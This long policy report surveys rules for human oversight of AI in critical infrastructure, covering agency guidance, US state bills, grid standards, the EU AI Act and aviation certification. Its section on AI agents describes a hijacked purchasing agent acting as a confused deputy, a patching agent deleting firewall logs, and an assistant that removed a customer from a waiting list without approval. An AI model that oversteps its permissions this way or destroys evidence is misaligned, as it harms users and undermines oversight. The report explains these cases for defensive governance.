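The agencies' advice most easily fits AI uses like their fictional generator project, in which AI predicts failures. The company sets targets in advance of 25 percent less downtime, 15 percent lower maintenance costs and a 10 percent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. It must protect the data in storage and in transit and log every access or change. Data collection must not use more than 80 percent of the network's bandwidth, to leave room for other traffic.

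In a separate passage on monitoring, the agencies describe a predictive maintenance system with read-only access to plant data. A simple statistical check flags outliers in the model's predictions, and operators see the results on a dashboard, ideally on their usual control-room screens. The company logs inputs and outputs with timestamps, restricts what the system can send over the network, and regularly has specialists attack it to find weaknesses.

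The two passages together describe a workable design. The plant pushes sensor readings to the AI, which predicts a failure and notifies the maintenance team. An engineer inspects the generator and decides whether to schedule a repair. If the AI fails, the company returns to its ordinary maintenance schedule.

The agencies' example lists early replacement as a risk, but it should also have listed a missed failure, which could be worse, especially if the company has cancelled routine inspections because it trusts the model. Even if read-only access prevents the AI from issuing a dangerous command, people may still leave failing equipment in service because the AI gave no warning.

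False alarms matter too, and the agencies advise operators to compare them with the number of real faults. Suppose a company has 200 generators, of which two will fail in the next 30 days. A model that detects 90 percent of coming failures and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy machines will produce, on average:

- 2 × 0.90 = 1.8 correct warnings
- 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false alarms

About 85 percent of the model's warnings are false, although it is right about 95 percent of healthy machines. Reducing the share of healthy machines it wrongly flags from about 5 percent to 0.5 percent would leave about one false alarm for every two correct warnings. Without that improvement, the maintenance team would soon have good reason to ignore the system.

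### From test rig to live plant

The agencies want operators to begin on equipment built for testing. Early tests can be crude, such as running the AI against a simple simulation, because the aim is to find obvious faults quickly. Later tests should use realistic systems that are not in service, including "hardware in the loop" setups, in which real control equipment runs against a simulated plant. An AI that works well in pure simulation may fail at this stage because a real controller responds late or uses an unexpected data format.

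The AI should move into the live plant only after enough of this testing, and testing should continue there. The agencies do not define "enough". They specify no number of hours, maximum error rate or independent examiner, so two operators could follow the advice with very different amounts of evidence.

### AI agents on office networks

Six agencies from the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) wrote the guidance on AI agents that CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), covers agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December guidance for operational technology. It still matters to power and water companies because their office systems hold passwords, maintenance orders and supplier contracts.

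The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task needs.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure, for example because the system checks permissions only when the agent starts.
- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way that nobody intended.
- **Structure:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out which component or decision caused an error.

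One of their scenarios shows how the first of these risks can grow. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker who takes over a minor tool used by the agent can then change contracts and approve payments through it. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone without that authority.

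The agencies' main remedy is least privilege. Each agent should have its own identity, and a central system should check every request as it arrives. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive credentials only when it needs them. No agent should be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs of its actions.

In another scenario, an agent that installs security updates has permission to write to almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the evidence. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

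The agencies also want a person to approve other actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The designer or operator should decide in advance which actions need approval. If the agent decided, it could misjudge a harmful action as harmless and take it without approval. For actions with moderate stakes, the agencies accept approval by several agents, but for high stakes they want a person's approval as well. This is sensible because agents whose models share a weakness may all approve the same mistake.

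Whether an action needs approval also depends on whether it can be undone. An agent that drafts a maintenance order can do little lasting damage if a person can cancel the order, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a pump's settings may leave the company unable to restart the pump. Operators should therefore keep earlier versions of the system and be able to restore one known to work. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a case from August in which an AI assistant booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, then could not undo the removal. The harm was minor, but the user had approved neither step, and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) used the case to remind organisations of its advice.

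Operators should deploy agents in stages, starting with little access and independence, granting more only if continued evaluation supports it, and removing access after failures. The agencies say that, for now, organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out giving an agent control of a water plant, even if a person approves each step. The approval rules would then serve mainly to stop an agent with a harmless job from moving into more dangerous work.

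### Montana dropped its shutdown duty

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is binding law, but its duty for AI in critical infrastructure is much weaker than the one its sponsor first proposed. Legislators removed the original bill's requirements for an off switch and a tested fallback.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the AI | The operator must be able to end the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No such duty |
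| Fallback | The operator must have a fallback and a plan to run the facility without the AI | No such duty |
| Risk policy | The operator must review and test it every year | The operator must write a "reasonable" policy after deploying the AI |
| Recognised frameworks | No mention | The policy must consider NIST's AI framework, an ISO/IEC standard or another recognised framework |

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* also reports that an amendment removed the shutdown requirement. The final version of the duty, in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), allows an operator to include a shutdown procedure in its policy but does not require one. The operator writes the policy after deployment and the Act sets no deadline, so an AI could control a facility for some time before the policy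 exists. The Act states no penalty for failing to write one, and a plan that an operator has prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance.

The duty is also narrower than its title. It applies to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision". The Act does not define that term, so it is unclear whether a model that adjusts a valve makes such a decision. The Act excludes AI meant for narrow procedural tasks, as well as chatbots that give information or recommendations if their terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

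The Act's main purpose is to protect private computing from state and local restrictions, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill's examples of such an interest included the ability to shut down an AI and return a facility to human control. The final text replaced that example with a risk management policy. The list of examples is open-ended, so Montana could still defend a future shutdown law, but the Act's text would support it less than the original bill would have. New Hampshire considered a bill to create a similar right to compute, but Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that it did not become law.

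### California's two failed bills

California's SB 833, by Senator Jerry McNerney, began as a statement of the legislature's intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure. CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025) shows that later versions required human oversight instead. Under the July 2025 text, a person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve each plan or action before it took effect. The bill covered only state agencies, so it would not have applied to private power companies.

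It also had a large exception. If an agency's own oversight staff decided that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system, they could review its actions periodically instead, which would have moved the person from in the loop to on the loop at best.

LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) records that the bill passed the Senate 37–0 and an Assembly committee 15–0. It stalled on 13 August 2026, when the Assembly Appropriations Committee held it. By then, the 1 July 2026 deadline for agencies to set up their oversight had passed.

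McNerney's other bill, SB 1011, applied to electricity and gas utilities. As introduced, it would have required human approval of every output from a "high-risk automated decision system" and 18 months of supervised testing before use. Its definition of such a system went well beyond AI. According to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* (2026), it would have covered valves that shut off gas when pressure changes or an earthquake strikes, and automatic reclosers, which cut power when they detect a fault on a line and restore it if the fault was temporary.

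These devices are deterministic safeguards. If a gas valve had to wait for approval during an earthquake, the human oversight rule would have disabled the protection. The California Municipal Utilities Association called the bill a "de-facto ban" on automated decisions by publicly owned utilities. McNerney and the unions that sponsored the bill worried that AI mistakes could cause blackouts or equipment failures, and that workers could lose their jobs. A narrower rule could have met the safety concern by requiring approval for a learned model's proposals while exempting tested trips and shut-off valves.

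The committee suggested that the state's Public Utilities Commission write standards for AI models instead. California Legislature's *Utility Infrastructure AI Safety, Oversight, and Workforce Protection Act* describes an amended bill that takes this approach and keeps human review for certain operations. The bill passed three committees, but LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026) shows that the Senate moved it to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 at McNerney's request.

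### Binding rules for the electricity grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Companies the standards cover must comply. According to FERC, the standards set the results a company must achieve in protecting critical computer systems, but the company chooses the technology and method.

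A utility that connects an AI to a covered control system must still protect that system. It might use push-only data transfer, but the standards do not prescribe that method. The standards also address security more than whether the AI's recommendations are sound, and an AI that is safe from hackers can still recommend switching off the wrong line.

Binding standards can take a long time to change. In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards that let utilities adopt virtualisation, in which one physical machine runs several software-based computers, many years after ordinary data centres had begun using it. Work on standards for AI is at an earlier stage. *Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) lists AI among the new risks against which NERC is checking its standards. Its recommendations include possible changes to the standards, new security guidance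 and continued monitoring of risks.

The roadmap also identifies a gap in coverage. A growing share of the grid's operational technology falls outside the standards for medium- and high-impact systems, according to the American Public Power Association. This includes equipment run by third parties and by some newly registered operators of inverter-based resources, such as solar farms and batteries. An AI service that manages hundreds of small sites could cause a large disturbance with a single bad command, even though each site may matter little on its own.

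### Does advice change practice?

Neither guidance document sets a compliance deadline or provides for inspections, so a company can endorse the principles without changing anything. Operators have little reason to pay for a second sensor, a test rig or regular practice in manual control, because skipping them saves money every year until something goes wrong.

Starting with advice may be reasonable because the agencies say that standards and tests for AI agents are still immature, and a law written too early may impose the wrong safeguard, as SB 1011 nearly did. Operators can also write the guidance into contracts with suppliers, but this mainly helps operators who already want to be careful and puts no pressure on those who never ask for such terms.

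Known practice broadly matches the advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes using machine learning to give its human operators real-time recommendations. California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant uses generative AI to search documents and help prepare regulatory filings, according to the state Senate committee's analysis. In Utility Dive, Marc Spieler of the chipmaker NVIDIA says humans will remain in the loop for now, though the article also reports concern that AI could bypass their decisions.

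This is weak evidence that the guidance works. ERCOT published its paper in August 2025, more than three months before the agencies issued their advice on operational technology, and NVIDIA sells the hardware that AI runs on. None of these accounts gives the number of operators that have set a threshold for leaving AI control or practised running their plant without it.

An earlier version of SB 833 would have produced some of the missing evidence. It required reports of serious AI incidents in critical infrastructure, within four hours if the public was still in urgent danger. Each report had to explain, as far as was known, how well human oversight had worked to detect or prevent the incident.

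## Which laws and international commitments require human oversight of AI?

The EU's AI Act has one of the most detailed human oversight duties in any law, but the duty does not apply yet. European water and power companies can run AI on their networks without meeting it until December 2027. South Korea's law has applied since January 2026, though the government promised not to impose fines at first. US federal agencies have had to meet an oversight rule for their own AI since April 2026. China spreads its requirements over several laws and a voluntary framework. Internationally, there is a treaty with one general sentence on oversight and a British proposal that other governments have not yet accepted.

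### How infrastructure AI becomes high-risk in the EU

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways for a system to become one. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or is itself such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. An AI that controls the doors of a lift could qualify this way. The second is through the list of uses in Annex III of the Act. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

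The European Commission published draft guidelines on these rules in May 2026. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft adds to point 2 the condition that the operator must be a "critical entity", meaning an organisation that its government has designated under a separate EU directive on resilience. The same program could therefore be high-risk at a designated water company but exempt from the duty at an undesignated one. The supplier may not know whether an operator is designated, because the draft lets operators keep their designation private and ask for compliance in their purchasing documents instead.

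The draft also interprets "safety component" narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes systems that only inform people or save money. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives these examples, among others:

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Controls a fire alarm | Predicts the load on a network |
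| Road traffic | Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Analyses traffic flow without changing any signals |
| Roads and bridges | Spots heavy objects on a weak bridge | Predicts when infrastructure will need maintenance |
| Electricity | Detects anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasts demand |

The distinctions are less clear than they look in the table. The Commission excludes predictive maintenance partly because the infrastructure can function without it. But the bridge in the Commission's example can also function without its monitor, and there the Commission treats this as a mark of a safety component, "comparable to an emergency button". For electricity, two of the example systems detect anomalies in grid data. The one that supports decisions on critical functions is high-risk, while the one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is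 not. A company selling such a detector could find support for either classification.

The July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), may change some of these answers, because the new definition of a safety component includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. In a draft published before the amendments were final, the Commission excluded a program that forecasts grid imbalances, while acknowledging that a malfunction could affect grid stability and the electricity supply. This exclusion is hard to reconcile with the amended definition, because a long blackout can kill people who depend on medical equipment at home.

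A system on the Annex III list can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to matter little for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a pipeline or a power line does more than a minor task. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. For infrastructure, the most important decision is whether a product is a safety component at all. A provider that decides it is not arguably has neither duty, because the product was never on the list, so that decision may leave no public record.

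The Act required the Commission to publish its guidelines on classifying high-risk AI by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. It has said it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor. Companies will not have to follow the final version, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

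### What Article 14 demands of the provider

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

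The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the design must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One of the Commission's examples of high-risk AI, a pressure sensor for a drinking-water network, shows what they could mean in practice:

- **Understand the system and monitor it.** The operator knows that the AI's readings become less reliable after a pump change, and can see when they start to drift.
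- **Stay aware of automation bias.** The training and the screen remind the operator that a steady reading may still be wrong.
- **Interpret the output.** The screen shows how uncertain an estimate of 4.2 bar is, so that the operator does not take it for a direct measurement.
- **Disregard, override or reverse it.** The operator can use a mechanical gauge instead and undo a valve change that the AI's reading caused.
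- **Intervene or stop.** A stop button or similar procedure brings the system to a halt in a safe state.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally allows an AI system to operate without a human in the loop, as long as a person can monitor it and intervene (a human on the loop). For example, a sensor may feed an automatic valve controller all day without anyone approving each reading. For less risky systems, a periodic review might be enough.

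Stopping the AI is easy, but a safe halt requires some other way to control the pressure, because the water must keep flowing. Article 14 sets the stop requirement but does not mention a fallback, so a provider that takes "safe state" seriously will have to design one or tell its customer to supply it.

The article requires the provider to design the system so that overseers can catch errors, but not to show that they actually do.

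### Two people must confirm a biometric match

The Act has a stricter, human-in-the-loop rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a station with a watch list. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer, the organisation using the system, acts on it.

The value of this check depends on the two reviewers working "separately". Suppose each reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten. If their errors are independent, both will accept only one false match in a hundred. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, the rate stays at one in ten. Even reviewers who work separately can make the same mistake when two faces look very alike, so the real rate will usually lie between these figures. The check does nothing about matches that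 the system misses, since nobody reviews those.

EU or national law can also lift the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers two reviewers disproportionate. This is a large exception because police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems, and their mistakes can get an innocent person detained.

### Article 15 permits a fallback but does not require one

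Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy levels and how it measured them. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider could declare that its leak detector finds 80 percent of leaks, and the buyer or a regulator would have to judge whether that is appropriate.

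Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. The Act says that providers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Because this wording is permissive, the Act does not expressly require the deterministic fallback that safety engineers would put around a learned model. Other EU laws may require one for particular machines, and a provider could struggle to show that a system is as resilient as possible if it lacks an obvious and inexpensive backup. However, a regulator that wants to insist on a fallback under the Act has to rely on its general wording.

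Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to guard against attacks specific to AI, such as corrupted training data and inputs altered to cause errors. The Digital Omnibus lets some products meet the article's security requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

### The deployer must assign competent overseers

Article 26 applies to the deployer, such as the water company that bought the sensor. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. A night-shift technician who can see that the AI is wrong but needs a manager's permission to override it lacks the authority the Act requires. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months. VDE, the German association for electrical engineering,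 also lists a duty to suspend use if a risk or malfunction arises.

Splitting the work this way makes sense because the provider knows the model and the deployer knows the plant, but oversight can still fail. The provider may write that "a qualified operator must monitor the output at all times", and the deployer may give the job to someone who already watches twelve other screens. Nobody is then really watching the sensor, even though both have paperwork to show.

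Providers and deployers that breach these requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms. However, the provider of an infrastructure system on the Annex III list assesses its own system before it goes into service. The Act doesn't require an outside inspection at that stage, so a regulator might not examine the system until something has gone wrong.

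Since February 2025, organisations have had a related duty to address the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems. The Digital Omnibus softened this into a duty to take measures that support literacy, and under the new text nobody has to guarantee a particular level of it. An operator can meet this duty with a short course, but Article 26 will require much greater competence.

### The postponement and who escapes it

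The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other Annex III uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. Its stated reasons for the delay include late standards and member states' slowness in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act.

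If a private company puts a high-risk system into service before the start date, the Act's duties apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A power company that installs an AI system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could run it for twenty years without having to meet Article 14. Infrastructure equipment often lasts that long, although AI software usually changes much faster. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design does not change.

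The Omnibus also removed machinery, such as industrial robots and presses, from the Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, and those must apply by 2 August 2028. Similarly, rule-makers must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write aviation rules.

### Can anyone audit these duties?

Critics argue that the oversight duty is too vague to check. An auditor can confirm that a control room has a stop button, but the text doesn't specify how quickly the button must work or how many of the AI's errors a "properly" informed operator should notice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts oversight with documentation, security and accuracy, for which regulators can set standards and thresholds. Whether oversight is effective depends on the specific person,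 system and conditions. Checklists are cheap, but an auditor using one can approve an arrangement that doesn't work. Realistic trials with operators cost far more and may need repeating when the system changes.

Technical standards are usually expected to fill in the details of the AI Act's requirements. A system that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, counts as complying with the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended one of August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

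One standard, EN 18286, is ready. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as setting requirements for a provider's quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control its own work. Digital Policy Alert dates its listing in the Official Journal to 14 October 2026. The standard can help an auditor find out who in a company is responsible for oversight, but it was not written to determine whether the oversight works.

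The standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, is still a draft, and the public could comment on it until 7 October 2026. Its table of contents, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists sections on many of the questions that Article 14 leaves open, including the time a person has to react, overloaded overseers, moving to a safe state and testing for automation bias. It distinguishes continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from review after the event. One section covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible.

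A section on reaction time could let auditors reject human safeguards that could never work, if it requires providers to compare how fast a hazard develops with how fast an operator can respond, and to record the result. The tank described earlier, for example, could fill in 250 seconds, while its operator needed ten minutes to respond. A pass mark for attention will be harder to set, because the same standard has to cover a grid controller and a recruiter reading job applications, and no single rate of caught errors suits both. The standard will probably let auditors check whether a provider tested its overseers but leave the provider to decide what result was good enough.

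The standards bodies have little time left to deal with the comments, approve a final text and publish it, because the Commission must then list it before December 2027. EN 18286 took about three months to get from adoption to listing. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published a non-binding guide to Article 14.

Vague wording also has an advantage, because courts can apply it to situations that no legislator foresaw, as they have long done with general duties such as "reasonable care". A judge could decide, for example, that a stop button nobody can reach in time is not effective oversight. But judges usually make such decisions after an accident, and engineers need the answer years earlier, when they are designing the control room.

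### South Korea's law is in force, with small fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, places extra duties on businesses that provide "high-impact" AI. This is AI that can significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in certain fields, including energy supply, drinking water, nuclear facilities, health care and transport. The businesses must manage the AI's risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, keep records and ensure that people supervise it.

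The Act specifies much less about that supervision than Article 14 does. It doesn't list what a supervisor must be able to do or expressly require a stop button, so the details depend on the government's decree and guidelines. It also distinguishes businesses that provide AI from "users" who receive it. A power company that buys an AI tool for its own control room may count as a user, in which case the duty would fall on the supplier.

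If a business neglects human supervision, the Ministry of Science and ICT can order it to correct the problem or suspend the service. The ministry can fine the business only if it disobeys, by up to 30 million won (roughly 20,000 US dollars). The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. For a large company, an order to suspend a service would be far more serious than the fine.

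### China has separate rules and plans a faster law

China has no single AI act comparable to the EU's. Its Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 gives people the right to refuse a decision made solely by a machine if it significantly affects them. This protects someone denied a loan by an algorithm, but it does little for the safety of a power station, where the AI's decisions concern turbines and valves.

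Ethics rules that took effect in December 2023 require organisations that develop highly autonomous decision systems for uses with safety or health risks to have outside experts examine their ethics review. This requirement gives people control over whether a project goes ahead, but it does not require anyone to oversee the finished system while it runs.

China's broadest statement on human control of AI is Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document published in September 2025 under the guidance of the national internet regulator. It treats loss of human control as a risk and recommends that people keep the final say at critical points. The framework sets no penalty, but Chinese companies have good reason to take it seriously because regulators often turn such documents into standards or binding rules.

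China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as the news outlet ifeng reported. The announcement creates no legal duties, and it is too early to tell whether the legislation will be one general law or more rules for particular uses.

### US federal agencies must have oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe

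In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, set the rule for the government's own AI in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rule covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be high-impact when it performs safety-critical functions in infrastructure such as dams and electrical grids.

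Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it and train the people who operate it. They must also ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use. Where practicable, they must give the AI an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, a requirement that goes further than Article 15 of the EU's Act. At a federal dam, for example, the fail-safe could be a fixed limit on how far the AI may open a gate, with manual control as the fallback.

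The memo gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place and required them to stop using high-impact AI that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement by finding in writing that meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The first ground is sensible, since waiting for human approval could be dangerous in an emergency. The second is broad enough that agencies could use it to avoid requirements that are merely inconvenient, so the strength of the requirements depends largely on how strictly OMB reviews the waivers.

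M-25-21 binds federal agencies but does not apply to national security systems. Private utilities, which own much of the American grid, do not have to follow it, though a company that sells AI to an agency may have to meet the same conditions under its contract. A later administration can replace the memo without asking Congress, just as M-25-21 replaced a memo that the previous administration issued in 2024.

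### The international commitments

In May 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The treaty requires each party to adopt or maintain "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and risks, but leaves each government to decide what is adequate. This provision does not explicitly require that a person be able to override an AI or switch it off, so a state could try to comply mainly through inspections and reporting duties.

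The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI binds a state only once the state has ratified it, a step that follows signing. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may either apply the convention's obligations or address the risks through other appropriate measures. The convention does not cover national defence. A power company could not be fined under the convention itself, and would be affected only if its government passed a law to implement it.

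The British government has proposed a more direct requirement with less legal force. On 30 November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office published a call by Prime Minister Andy Burnham for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

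The compact is still a proposal and does not bind any country, including Britain. The G20 has no court and cannot fine its members, so even a signed compact would probably depend on each government choosing to act on it. It could still help if it defined "control" for systems that act faster than a person can, which Burnham's call does not do. In September, a parliamentary committee asked for a British AI law, but according to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come first.

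## How do aviation, nuclear power, medicine, road transport and finance approve AI?

Regulators in these five sectors mostly fit AI into approval systems that they built for older technology. For example, a maker of aircraft equipment must supply more evidence when a failure could do more harm, whether or not the equipment contains a neural network. The sectors differ in how much they let a machine do without human approval. For now, aviation and nuclear regulators want people to make the important decisions. Robotaxis and trading programs act without anyone approving each action, and some insulin pumps adjust a patient's dose while the patient sleeps.

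### Levels of authority in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much authority it has. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 describes three levels, each with two parts:

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive or analyse | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Makes every decision and takes every action |
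| 2A (cooperation) and 2B (collaboration) | Can choose actions and carry them out | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing |

Suppose a storm closes the destination airport. A Level 1B system might rank the alternatives, and the pilot would choose one and fly there. A Level 2 system could enter the new route and begin the turn itself while the pilot watched. The pilot stays accountable in both cases. EASA acknowledges that Level 3 will require rethinking accountability, because the system then has full authority.

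EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered them as of September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation, so applicants do not yet have binding AI rules.

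In June 2026, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on Level 3, including operations with no human user present. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A approvals before 2035 and expects Level 3B approvals in 2050.

Pilots' unions want stricter limits on AI. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers and that rules should not give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. Level 2 would conflict with that position because the AI can act before the pilot agrees.

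EASA (2026) warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask whether the person can realistically do what is expected of them in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. For example, a pilot might be able to supervise an AI's route changes on a quiet flight but have no attention to spare for them during an engine fire.

### How critical an aviation AI may be

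Aviation engineers give each piece of software a design assurance level, or DAL, from A to E. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic and Level E for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more rigorous development and testing.

EASA's concept paper limits the first AI applications by these levels. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, only up to Level C. The limit for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, is Level D. EASA set these limits because there is not yet an agreed way to meet some of its most demanding objectives at the higher levels.

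EASA also blocks a common way around such a limit. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes give a component a lower level because an independent component backs it up. EASA does not allow this reduction inside an AI component for now, so a company could not bring a neural network in charge of a Level A function down to Level C by adding a simple, trusted backup. The Simplex architecture relies on such a backup to make an unverified controller acceptable, so EASA's early policy is stricter than the engineering argument for Simplex would suggest.

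The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes a similar gradual approach. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* recommends gaining experience on small drones, experimental aircraft and less critical functions before moving to passenger flights. The FAA expects its existing regulations to work for many AI systems because they require results, such as equipment performing its intended function, without prescribing how to achieve them.

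Its detailed software guidance is a poorer fit, because it expects engineers to trace software to written requirements that a learned model lacks. A standard safety analysis also requires engineers to list the ways a system could fail, which they struggle to do for a neural network. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing as a partial answer. EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, is preparing a machine learning standard called ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

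The FAA also tells its staff and industry to avoid describing AI as if it were a person. An AI may perform autopilot functions, but the FAA says it cannot be a copilot. Someone who thinks of it as a colleague may expect it to fail as a human would, or may lose track of who is responsible for it. The FAA holds the designer responsible for the system's performance.

### Models that learn in service

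The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI finishes training before certification and does not change in use, while learning AI continues to change as it operates. The maker can retrain learned AI on flight data, but each new version must go through safety assurance before release.

AI that keeps learning in operation is much harder to approve. Suppose an airline installs identical learning models in two aircraft, one flying mostly in Norway and the other in Spain. After a year the models differ, and the maker's original tests cover neither. A model may also get worse by learning something false. The FAA therefore treats learning AI as a research topic that may need new regulations, perhaps with repeated certification. EASA told Halldale that its current proposal does not permit learning during operations in certified environments.

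This process is slow even for a modest application such as PilotEye, a camera system that detects other aircraft but leaves pilots to avoid them. Its developer, Daedalean, applied for approval at Level C, the highest that EASA's concept paper would accept. According to AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025), EASA and the FAA had completed two of four planned audits by June 2025, and Daedalean expected certification by the end of that year. In October 2025, the US pilots' association AOPA reported that regulators had not yet certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

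Aviation does let automation overrule people in one narrow case. Under international rules, pilots must now follow their collision avoidance system when it conflicts with an air traffic controller. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. One crew's system told them to climb, but a controller told them to descend, and they obeyed the controller. The other crew followed their own system and also descended. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

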